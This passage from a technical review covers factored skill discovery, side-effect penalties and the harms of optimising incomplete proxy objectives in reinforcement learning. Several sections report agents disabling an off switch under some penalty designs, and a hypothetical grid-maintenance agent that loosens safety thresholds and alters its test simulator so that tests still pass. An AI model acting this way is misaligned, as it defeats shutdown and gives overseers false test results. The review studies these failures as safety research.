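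Hu and colleagues extend this count to variables that depend on one another. When one object moves another, the effect of one component depends on the setting of the other. If no variable depends on more than $p$ others, the number of trials grows as $k^{1+p}$, which is 125 for $k = 5$ and $p = 2$. These counts assume an ideal learner that knows which components affect which variables. The high-level policy in their experiments used a standard learning algorithm and did not plan its trials this way.

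### How well the components separate

Hu and colleagues tested whether each component controlled only its own variable. Their baseline was a version of DIAYN with the same component labels but a reward based on the whole state. They ran each set of trained skills for 100,000 steps with random settings, then calculated two scores. Disentanglement measures the extent to which each component affects only one variable, and informativeness measures how accurately the label predicts the states the agent will visit.

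| Environment | Disentanglement: DUSDi | Baseline | Informativeness: DUSDi | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner: one agent collects ammunition and shoots targets | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle: ten agents, each with its own station | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| iGibson: a household robot with a remote control | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The baseline skills were almost as predictable as those of DUSDi, but their components were badly mixed up, as we would expect from the example of the door and the lamp. A reward based on the whole state can produce distinct behaviours, but it gives the agent no reason to arrange them by variable.

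The separation helped with tasks that involved several variables. In the same three environments, DUSDi learned tasks faster than DIAYN and reached higher rewards. It also beat two distance-based methods, METRA and CSD, on most tasks. On a simulated walking robot, it did about as well as earlier methods. The walker's tasks mostly required moving its whole body from place to place, so controlling several variables separately helped little.

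DUSDi also worked from images in Multi-Particle after a separately trained encoder extracted the objects. On the two tasks tested, it did about as well as when it was given the variables directly.

These comparisons used only three training runs per method, and DUSDi's designers chose the variables carefully. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah point out that the designers also used their knowledge of the later tasks to decide which parts of the observation the skills should control. The results therefore reflect both the benefit of well-chosen variables and how well the method uses them.

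### How much of the world the skills reach

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested exploration in FourRooms, a gridworld with one tool to collect in each room. The state has five variables: the agent's position and, for each of the four tools, whether the agent has picked it up. There are 16 combinations of collected tools, so an agent that never picked one up could reach only about a sixteenth of the states.

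They gave each method 16 skills. For the focused methods and DUSDi, they assigned two skills to each tool and the other eight to position. They then ran every skill sequence of a given length and recorded what fraction of all states the agent could end in. The scores below are areas under the curve of this fraction against sequence length.

| Original method | Unfocused skills | Focused skills | Improvement |
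|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 times |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 times |

DUSDi's skills explored about as well as the focused skills. DUSDi has no LSD version because DUSDi requires a reward based on mutual information.

The focused skills also helped agents learn a task that required collecting all four tools and reaching the bottom-right corner within 320 steps. Agents with unfocused skills failed, while agents with focused skills or DUSDi's skills learned it about equally well. The pattern was similar with 8 or 24 skills.

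Some of the improvement comes from information that the unfocused methods did not have. The designers reserved half of the 16 skills for the tools, while the unfocused methods were given no indication that the tools mattered. Testing a method with the same allocation but a whole-state reward would help separate the effect of the allocation from that of the per-variable reward.

The experiment was also very small. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. Each focused skill had only one target variable, so the sum in the general formula never had more than one term. Colaço Carr and colleagues expect their method to work in larger environments because the three original methods do. This is reasonable, but they did not test it in these gridworlds.

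### Rewarding distance for every variable

Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah combine the components of DUSDi with a reward for distance. Their method, SUSD, trains a function $\phi_i$ for each variable and uses the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \langle \phi_i(s_{t+1}^i) - \phi_i(s_t^i),\, z^i \rangle$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger when variable $i$ changes in a way that a learned model did not predict. Without this weight, an agent could earn most of its reward from variables that are easy to change, such as the position of its own arm, and neglect an object that it rarely manages to lift. As the agent gets better at moving the object, the model learns to predict the result, so the weight falls.

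In a simulated kitchen, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah ran randomly chosen skills for 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent completed a task. With SUSD, butter was in the pot for an average of 40 steps and a meatball for 59. With DUSDi, the averages were 0 and 2.5. The results varied a lot between runs, and 40 steps is only 0.4% of the total, but random skills that complete a task even occasionally give later training some successes to learn from. SUSD also generally did better when the agent was trained on kitchen and Multi-Particle tasks.

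Unlike DUSDi, SUSD does not penalize a component for affecting other variables. It reaches more of the state space in these tests, but that does not mean it causes fewer side effects.

Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah also found that performance depends on the choice of variables. In 2D Gunner, they started with one variable each for the agent, the ammunition and the targets. Performance got worse when they split the agent's variable into two random parts, and also when they merged it with the ammunition's. In Multi-Particle, treating each agent and its station as one variable worked better than treating them separately.

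Splitting the state too finely causes problems because the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. Suppose one skill should make the lamp and the door match, so that the lamp is on exactly when the door is open, and another should make them differ. If each skill produces its two possible outcomes equally often, an observer can't tell which skill ran from either variable alone, but can tell with certainty from both. To train such skills, a designer has to treat the lamp and the door as one compound variable.

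### A different objective for each variable

The best skill reward may also depend on the variable. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal-D with METRA for its position and DIAYN for its turning rate. METRA suits position because the robot can keep moving further away. Turning rate is limited, so the robot gains more from learning several clearly different values, which suits DIAYN.

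They compared this mixture with other choices in simulation. The diversity scores below measure how much the skills differ in average position or turning rate. The last column shows how often a high-level policy using the skills reached a given location on rough ground.

| Skill reward | Diversity of position | Diversity of turning rate | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN on both variables together | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
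| METRA on both variables together | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN on each variable | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA on each variable | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA on position, DIAYN on turning rate | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |

The mixture was the only choice that did reasonably well on both variables, though it did not have the highest diversity for either. Its success rate also came close to the 87% achieved with a hand-designed walking controller, but success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the mixture. METRA did better on the two variables together than on each one separately, so splitting the state into variables was not enough by itself.

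Cathomen and colleagues also give each variable an adjustable weight. During training, they choose the weights at random, multiply each variable's reward by its weight and include the weights in the policy's input. The policy can then learn what to do when two components conflict, such as one for standing still and one for walking. After training, an operator can change the weights to give priority to one variable. The weights made the skills easier to distinguish, especially for variables trained with DIAYN.

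A skill reward does not account for whether a movement is safe for a real robot. Cathomen and colleagues therefore add penalties for straining the joints and a separately weighted "style" reward for standing in a stable posture. With the style reward, the share of steps with unwanted thigh contact fell from about 4% to 0.03%, and the skills became easier to tell apart.

The robot learned all its skills in simulation and used them on real hardware without further training. An operator could set the skill components separately and combine them, for example to walk while tilting the body or turn while crouching. This required changing the skill several times within each training episode. When the skill stayed the same throughout an episode, the robot tended to keep doing what it had started, even after the operator gave it a new skill label.

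### Variables the agent can only move through contact

Hu and colleagues note that a designer who already knows which values a variable should take can fix the discriminator in advance instead of learning it. If each setting of a component corresponds to a particular value of its variable, the skill reward becomes a reward for reaching that value. They tried a milder version in iGibson by restricting a robot's position to the area near a whiteboard, and the robot learned various ways of wiping the board.

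Reaching a chosen value is harder when the agent can affect the variable only at rare moments. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, study this problem in air hockey, where the agent controls a paddle but the target variable is the puck's position. Most of the time, the paddle's movements don't affect the puck. The agent compares recorded states with later ones to learn which states it can reach, but few of these comparisons show what happens around a hit.

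Shen and colleagues train the agent more often on states where the paddle and the puck are close together. This raised the success rate of a real air-hockey robot from 25% to 60%. The designer has to specify roughly how close the two objects must be to interact, so the method requires some knowledge of how one variable affects another.

*SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a list of state variables, but it rewards skills for causing one variable to affect another, such as using a tool on an object. In a house with many objects, no set of skills could cover every possible state, and a reward for diversity alone often produces simple skills that are of little use for later tasks.

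## How should changes to the other variables be penalised?

A designer who wants a skill to leave other variables unchanged should penalise changes to those variables directly. DUSDi instead penalises the information that the other variables carry about the skill. This protects those variables less well, because skills that all cause the same damage are not penalised for it. DUSDi's penalty is better suited to training skill components that have to work at the same time.

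Without a penalty, a robot rewarded only for the position of its gripper receives the same reward whether or not it knocks over a cup of coffee on the way.

### Two ways to count a spilled cup

Colaço Carr and colleagues use the gripper and the cup to criticise DUSDi. Suppose two equally likely skills move the gripper to different places, and the cup starts upright. DUSDi's penalty grows with the mutual information between the skill and the cup's state. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead measure side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between the start and end of the skill.

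| Skills that knock the cup over | Information | Expected side effects |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| one of the two | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| both | 0 | 1 |

The information penalty is lower when both skills spill the coffee than when only one does, although the damage is twice as great. This is because the cup can be used to tell which skill ran if only one of them spills, but not if both do. A higher penalty strength would only increase the advantage of having both skills spill the coffee.

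The robot could also remove the information by making the clumsy skill careful, but DUSDi's objective gives it no reason to prefer this. It can't do this at all if the gripper has to hit the cup to reach one of its two places. To keep both skills and avoid the penalty, the robot must then hit the cup on the way to the other place too.

The learned version of the penalty can also underestimate how much a skill affects the other variables, because a discriminator gives only a lower bound on mutual information, and a poor discriminator gives a loose one. If only one skill spills the coffee and the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.7, the estimate is 0.49 bits instead of 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty should use an upper bound, but they chose a lower bound because upper bounds are complicated to compute.

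They also keep the penalty strength below 1, so that the agent can still learn to control a variable when this requires changing another. Suppose a robot can open a crate only with a crowbar, and the crowbar's position then reveals the setting of the crate's component as clearly as the crate does. The reward for controlling the crate is 1 bit and the penalty for moving the crowbar is $\lambda$ bits, which leaves 0.9 bits when $\lambda = 0.1$ and nothing when $\lambda = 1$.

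### Measuring the change itself

Colaço Carr and colleagues require a side-effects penalty to be positive if any non-target variable ends up different from how it started, and zero otherwise. In their experiments they use a weighted distance between the start state and the end state:

$$\ell(s_0, s_T, \mathcal{V}_z^c) = \lambda \sqrt{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}_z^c} \left(\frac{\|s_T^j - s_0^j\|}{m_j}\right)^2}$$

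Here $m_j$ is the largest possible distance between two values of variable $j$. Dividing by it puts variables with different units on a common scale, so each contributes at most $\lambda$. Knocking over a cup contributes the full $\lambda$, and moving a tenth of the way across a room contributes $\lambda/10$. The scaling reflects a variable's range but not its importance. If boiler pressure can vary from 0 to 1,000, a dangerous rise of 20 contributes only $\lambda/50$.

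Colaço Carr and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 for VIC and DIAYN and to 2 for LSD. A strength of 10 is a heavy penalty for VIC because, with 16 equally likely skills, the restricted reward cannot exceed $\log 16$, or about 2.8. A skill that knocks the cup over more than about 28% of the time therefore scores below zero, however easy it is to recognise.

Because of the square root, each further side effect adds less to the penalty than the one before. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is 10 for one broken cup, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. A designer who minds the third broken cup as much as the first could add up the separate contributions instead.

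The VIC version compares only the first and last states, so a skill can change any non-target variable without penalty if it restores it by the end. This is often useful. For example, a skill for collecting an object treats the agent's position as a non-target variable, and in the experiments the agent learned to collect the object and walk back to where it started. But the same rule would also let a robot block a fire exit without penalty until the skill ends. The DIAYN version applies the penalty at every step, so a temporary change is penalised for as long as it lasts, and a permanent change is penalised more the earlier it happens.

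Comparing states can also miss how the agent made a change. When Cathomen and colleagues added a box's position to the variables their four-legged robot should control, the robot often learned to push the box by colliding with it forcefully. A penalty based only on positions would be the same if a gentle push had moved the box to the same place.

### The plants in ForageWorld

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared the two penalties in ForageWorld, a gridworld with two kinds of resource and three plants. Walking over a plant destroys it permanently. The state has six variables: the agent's position, the amount collected of each resource, and whether each plant has been destroyed. They assigned two skills to each resource and twelve to position for both the focused methods and DUSDi. Each skill ran for up to 20 steps.

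The true task was to collect two units of each resource and reach the bottom-right corner within 60 steps without destroying any plants. Agents with unfocused skills failed even when they received the true reward. Agents with focused skills did significantly better than agents with DUSDi's skills. DUSDi's resource skills tended to trample nearby plants, as the cup example would suggest.

In a second test, the agents received a proxy reward of 1 for collecting the resources and reaching the corner, regardless of the plants. Colaço Carr and colleagues still measured success by the true task. All three focused methods succeeded, while the agents with unfocused skills or DUSDi's skills earned the proxy reward in ways that reduced their true reward.

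The proxy reward gave no agent a reason to spare the plants. The protection came entirely from the skills, because the high-level policy chose among skills that already avoided plants. If the agent had kept adjusting those skills to the proxy reward, it would have had no reason to keep avoiding plants.

The designers had also included the plants among the state variables and left them out only of the task reward. The comparison with DUSDi is still informative because DUSDi had the same variables and the same allocation of skills. But this was a small gridworld in which only the agent changed anything, which is the easiest case for a penalty based on the starting state.

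### When the same effect is good enough

A designer may want equal influence when several components run at once. Suppose a car's steering component slows the car slightly, by the same amount at every setting. The high-level policy can then change direction without changing speed, and use the speed component to make up for the constant loss. If each steering setting slowed the car by a different amount, the policy would have to adjust the speed whenever it changed direction.

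A distance penalty works badly here because it does not distinguish between the effects of different components. Suppose one component controls a door while another either switches a lamp or leaves it alone, with equal probability. A distance penalty on the door's component would count every change in the lamp as a side effect, even though the lamp's component caused it. The average penalty would be $\lambda/2$, while the reward for controlling the lamp is only 1 bit, so with $\lambda$ above 2 the agent would do better never to touch the lamp. The information penalty is zero because the lamp's state carries no information about the door's setting.

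DUSDi's high disentanglement scores show that it achieves this kind of independence. In the Multi-Particle environment, Hu and colleagues used this separation to update each component only from the parts of the task reward that it affected, which made learning much faster.

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) applied DUSDi's objective to a real two-armed robot on wheels. The robot learned its skill components in a rough simulator and then learned tasks in the real world in less than an hour each. In one task it had to look at objects, keep a bag close and sweep up rubbish at the same time. The training included a separate safety reward to discourage behaviour that could damage the robot. DUSDi's information penalty would not have done this, since it does not penalise dangerous behaviour that is the same at every setting.

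DUSDi also treats a fragile object, such as a cup, as something to control. The cup would have its own skill component, and the agent would earn a reward for knocking the cup over at some settings of that component and leaving it upright at others. A high-level policy could learn to choose the harmless settings if its task reward accounted for the cup, but a reward that omits the cup would provide no incentive to choose them.

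### Changed compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define a side-effects penalty by two choices, a baseline state to compare with and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the state where the skill starts as the baseline. Damage from one skill therefore becomes part of the baseline for the next, and a later skill that repairs the damage is penalised unless the damaged variable is its target.

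*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that a starting-state baseline also penalises changes the agent did not cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. If the agent can prevent such changes, the penalty gives it a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the sushi. With a starting-state baseline, two of the three penalties led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, which stopped the person from eating it.

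The designer can instead compare the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person then eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

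Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, and has nothing to gain from breaking it later. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several more steps, both with and without the initial action, and compare the results.

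Even this can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a house. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase at that moment. It is penalised whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. It would have a reason if the penalty compared the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, because the vase would then have stayed intact, and closing the door keeps it intact.

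The agent should therefore undo its effect on the door but not its rescue of the vase. The rescue was the purpose of the task, and a baseline cannot determine which effects are. The 2020 paper suggests using a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

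"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, and a penalty measured against that outcome is useless because spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty by comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a bad baseline outcome is not a contradiction, because baselines in this literature serve to measure impact and not to judge performance.

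The baseline can also change over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an adviser's influence against what a person would do unaided, but acknowledges that people's unaided competence declines with disuse. After that decline, a person's original competence is no longer an accurate baseline for what they would do without the adviser.

Random events also complicate the penalty. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent should not interfere on those visits, and should not break the vase on the others. The penalty should compare each visit with the same visit without the agent's actions, not with an average visit, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

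### Penalising lost options

The three best-known methods measure what the agent can still achieve instead of how far each variable has moved. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper, is the average loss in the ability to reach each possible state:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline and $R(s;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $y$. Suppose a room has two vases, so there are four states, and ignore how long it takes to reach them. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent would have no reason to spare the other. Under relative reachability,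 there is no penalty for switching on a lamp, because the agent can switch it off again, whereas the distance penalty would be the full $\lambda$.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a set of extra reward functions $R_i$ and asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

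The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The extra rewards don't have to reflect what the designer wants. In one gridworld, five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because a disruption such as pushing a crate into a corner makes many different goals harder to achieve.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that people can still switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to earn almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with an inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it also covered gains. The disadvantage is that the formula also penalises improvements that people would welcome.

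The basic version of the formula still failed to protect the off switch in Turner and colleagues' tests. An agent that does nothing for one step can disable the switch on the next, so the one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1. With their discount factor of 0.996, comparing with an actual shutdown would give a difference of 250. A version that simulated further ahead would impose a much larger penalty.

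In the future-task method, from the 2020 paper, the agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen task after the current one. On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to save the sushi in case a later task needed it. The method therefore gives the agent full credit for a future task only up to the level it could have reached by following the baseline. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere and produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

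The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. In the box test, the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner. In the coin test, it had to collect two coins without getting either of two boxes stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
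| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

With three boxes in the coin test, the exact method ran out of memory and the neural network averaged about one side effect per episode. The distance penalty takes far less computation because it only subtracts one list of variables from another.

Measuring options also doesn't determine which changes matter. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so if the state includes both a vase and a twig on the floor, the agent receives the same penalty for snapping the twig as for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback.

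## What happens to variables the objective leaves out?

An agent usually makes an omitted variable worse if doing so lets it improve the named variables. When the omitted and named variables depend on the same money, time or space, a strong optimiser keeps diverting that resource from the omitted variable until none is left. An omitted variable that doesn't need the same resources may be unharmed.

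In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) claimed that a system whose objective depends on only $k$ of $n$ variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell gave no proof and did not specify when the claim holds.

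### A model with a shared constraint

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which it does. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a robot receives an objective that names only $J$ of them. An attribute is a state variable scaled so that more is always better. The model has four parts:

- The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
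- A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. More of anything therefore uses up some of a shared resource.
- Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy objective $\tilde U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in the $J$ named attributes and ignores the rest.

The robot moves continuously through possible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest achievable value. The model does not specify its path, so the results hold for any optimisation method.

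Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Let each attribute's floor be 0, since the square of a number increases with the number only when it is positive.

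If the system optimises all four attributes, each ends at 5 and the total is 20. Suppose instead that the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective because they are easier to measure. Those two end at $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07 each, the other two end at 0, and the total is 14.1.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, and then shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first:

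| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system reaches the best possible state but continues past it because its proxy score is still rising. The last step adds the least to the proxy score, 0.14, and takes the most off the total, 1.86. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version of the example, utility also rose, levelled off and then fell, and every choice of two named attributes eventually led to a loss.

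### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any proxy that omits at least one attribute. If the state converges to some $s^*$, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value there.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose an omitted attribute $k$ is above its floor in $s^*$, the state with the highest proxy score. Because $C$ is strictly increasing, lowering $k$ slightly frees some of the resource, which the robot can use to raise a named attribute $j$ a little. The proxy ignores $k$ and increases with $j$, so the new state has a higher proxy score than $s^*$, which is a contradiction.

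The theorem does not show that the final state is bad. If the floor for diversity were a level that everyone found acceptable, driving diversity down to it might do little harm. Theorem 2 deals with how bad things can get. It concerns the set of states that are possible and have at least some chosen utility $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

The condition is that this set is compact for every $u$. Since $C$ and $U$ are continuous, the set is already closed, so it only needs to be bounded. This means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below $u$.

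The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can drive utility as low as one likes, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. More exactly, for any utility level $u$, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimising the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or lower whenever the floor of $k$ is below $B$. If the proxy score keeps fluctuating instead of settling, utility may recover temporarily, but it keeps returning to that level.

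Compactness is enough because it guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor of $k$ is low enough, the robot can lower $k$ from that state and raise a named attribute, which gives a higher score. The states with the highest scores overall must therefore have utility below $u$, and the robot ends up in one of them.

A smaller example shows what the condition rules out. Measure two attributes relative to today's levels, let $x + y \le 0$, and let the proxy be $x$ alone. Suppose a shortage of either attribute gets rapidly worse as it grows:

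$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$$

Utility today is −2. Optimising $x$ lowers it to about −3.1 if the floor of $y$ is −1, to about −148 if the floor is −5, and to about −22,000 if the floor is −10. If instead $U = x + y$, each unit taken from $y$ adds one unit to $x$, so the robot can continue forever without lowering utility. The condition fails here because the states with utility of at least −1 form an endless strip.

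Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect the condition to diminishing returns. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The condition holds if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of single-attribute terms, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resource, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. The assumption about sensitivity is fairly realistic, because many real goods have diminishing returns.

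### Where the argument is weaker

The loss occurs because all four attributes share one constraint. Suppose instead that the squares of revenue and engagement could add up to at most 50, and the squares of diversity and well-being to at most 98. The system could then raise revenue and engagement from 1 to 5 while the other two stayed at 7, for a total of 24. It would gain nothing by lowering the omitted attributes, although it would have no reason to protect them either.

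The model excludes such cases by assuming that every attribute uses the same resource, and it also excludes cases in which one attribute helps another. An omitted variable can end up with a good value if the variables in the objective depend on it, as with the machine in Guestrin and Gordon's example.

Floors limit the damage too. In Theorem 2, the floor is chosen to make the outcome as bad as desired, so the theorem does not imply unlimited losses when the floors are already fixed. In the recommendation example with floors at 0, naming three attributes instead of two gives a total of 17.3, above the starting total of 16. An incomplete objective is most dangerous when the variables it omits start at high values. If all four attributes start lower, at 3, naming only two still raises the total from 12 to 14.1.

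The agent may also stop optimising early, or its goal may not require much optimisation. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's claim is probably true when the agent maximises or minimises some variables and so pushes them to unusual values. The claim is less obvious when the variables only need to reach plausible values. But a modest target can still require extreme measures if the agent has to hit it precisely. An agent that must keep a room at exactly 20 degrees might seal the windows and lock the door, because every visitor changes the temperature slightly.

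### Naming every variable is not enough

Leaving out a variable is only one way to get an objective wrong. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a simplified measure, such as step count in place of health, is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth considers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model insightful but too limited, because a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

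Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may not weigh them as people do. They assume that the set of possible states is bounded and consider its Pareto frontier, the states in which raising any attribute requires lowering another. They prove that some such proxy leads to utility of $\eta$ or less, however it is optimised, if and only if some state on the frontier has utility of $\eta$ or less.

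In the recommendation example, the worst state on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, for a total of 10. A weighted sum that includes all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others comes close to this, with a total of about 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 from leaving out two attributes. Including every variable therefore doesn't guarantee a good result if the weights are badly wrong.

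Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that match human values almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about the value of three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. If it optimises strongly, it will cause the crash. With a continuous range of states, such a proxy exists however small the permitted disagreement is, because a very narrow spike in value at a bad state is enough. They acknowledge that their spike is not a natural function, and that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

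To be thorough, a designer might also reward variables that matter only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this can turn out very badly. Their agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. On each step it can try to leave, and succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. After leaving, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward $M$, and returns to the common state.

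Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves earns an average of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. The agent then stays there, since staying earns 1 per step and always moving earns only about 0.21. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The mistake is serious here because the agent can visit the goal only rarely but can stay in the intermediate state as long as it likes.

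Rewards learned from people's choices can contain this mistake by accident. People often choose something because of what they expect it to lead to, but a standard learning method treats the choice as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps by the long-run value of the states those steps lead to, the method learns that value instead of the reward. In an earlier study they describe, an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of completing the level.

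### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests, but not on the margin of safety. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

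The main theorem of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the true reward $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger \,\|\, v)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest true reward that counts as safe, and $v$ is slightly more than the expected true reward from maximising an objective unrelated to people's preferences. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $v$. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. When $p$ is small, the proxy has to rank many safe outcomes correctly, because most of them will be unattainable.

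The bound depends heavily on these numbers. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. For a coding agent, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer the reward of one outcome from the rewards of others. An additive reward lacks this independence. With forty yes-or-no variables and one term for each, about forty numbers determine the rewards of more than a trillion states. An extension of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward, but the groups of outcomes must still be independent. The bound is therefore a concern for preferences with little structure, and it does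 not show that a designer needs terabytes to specify a reward over well-chosen variables.

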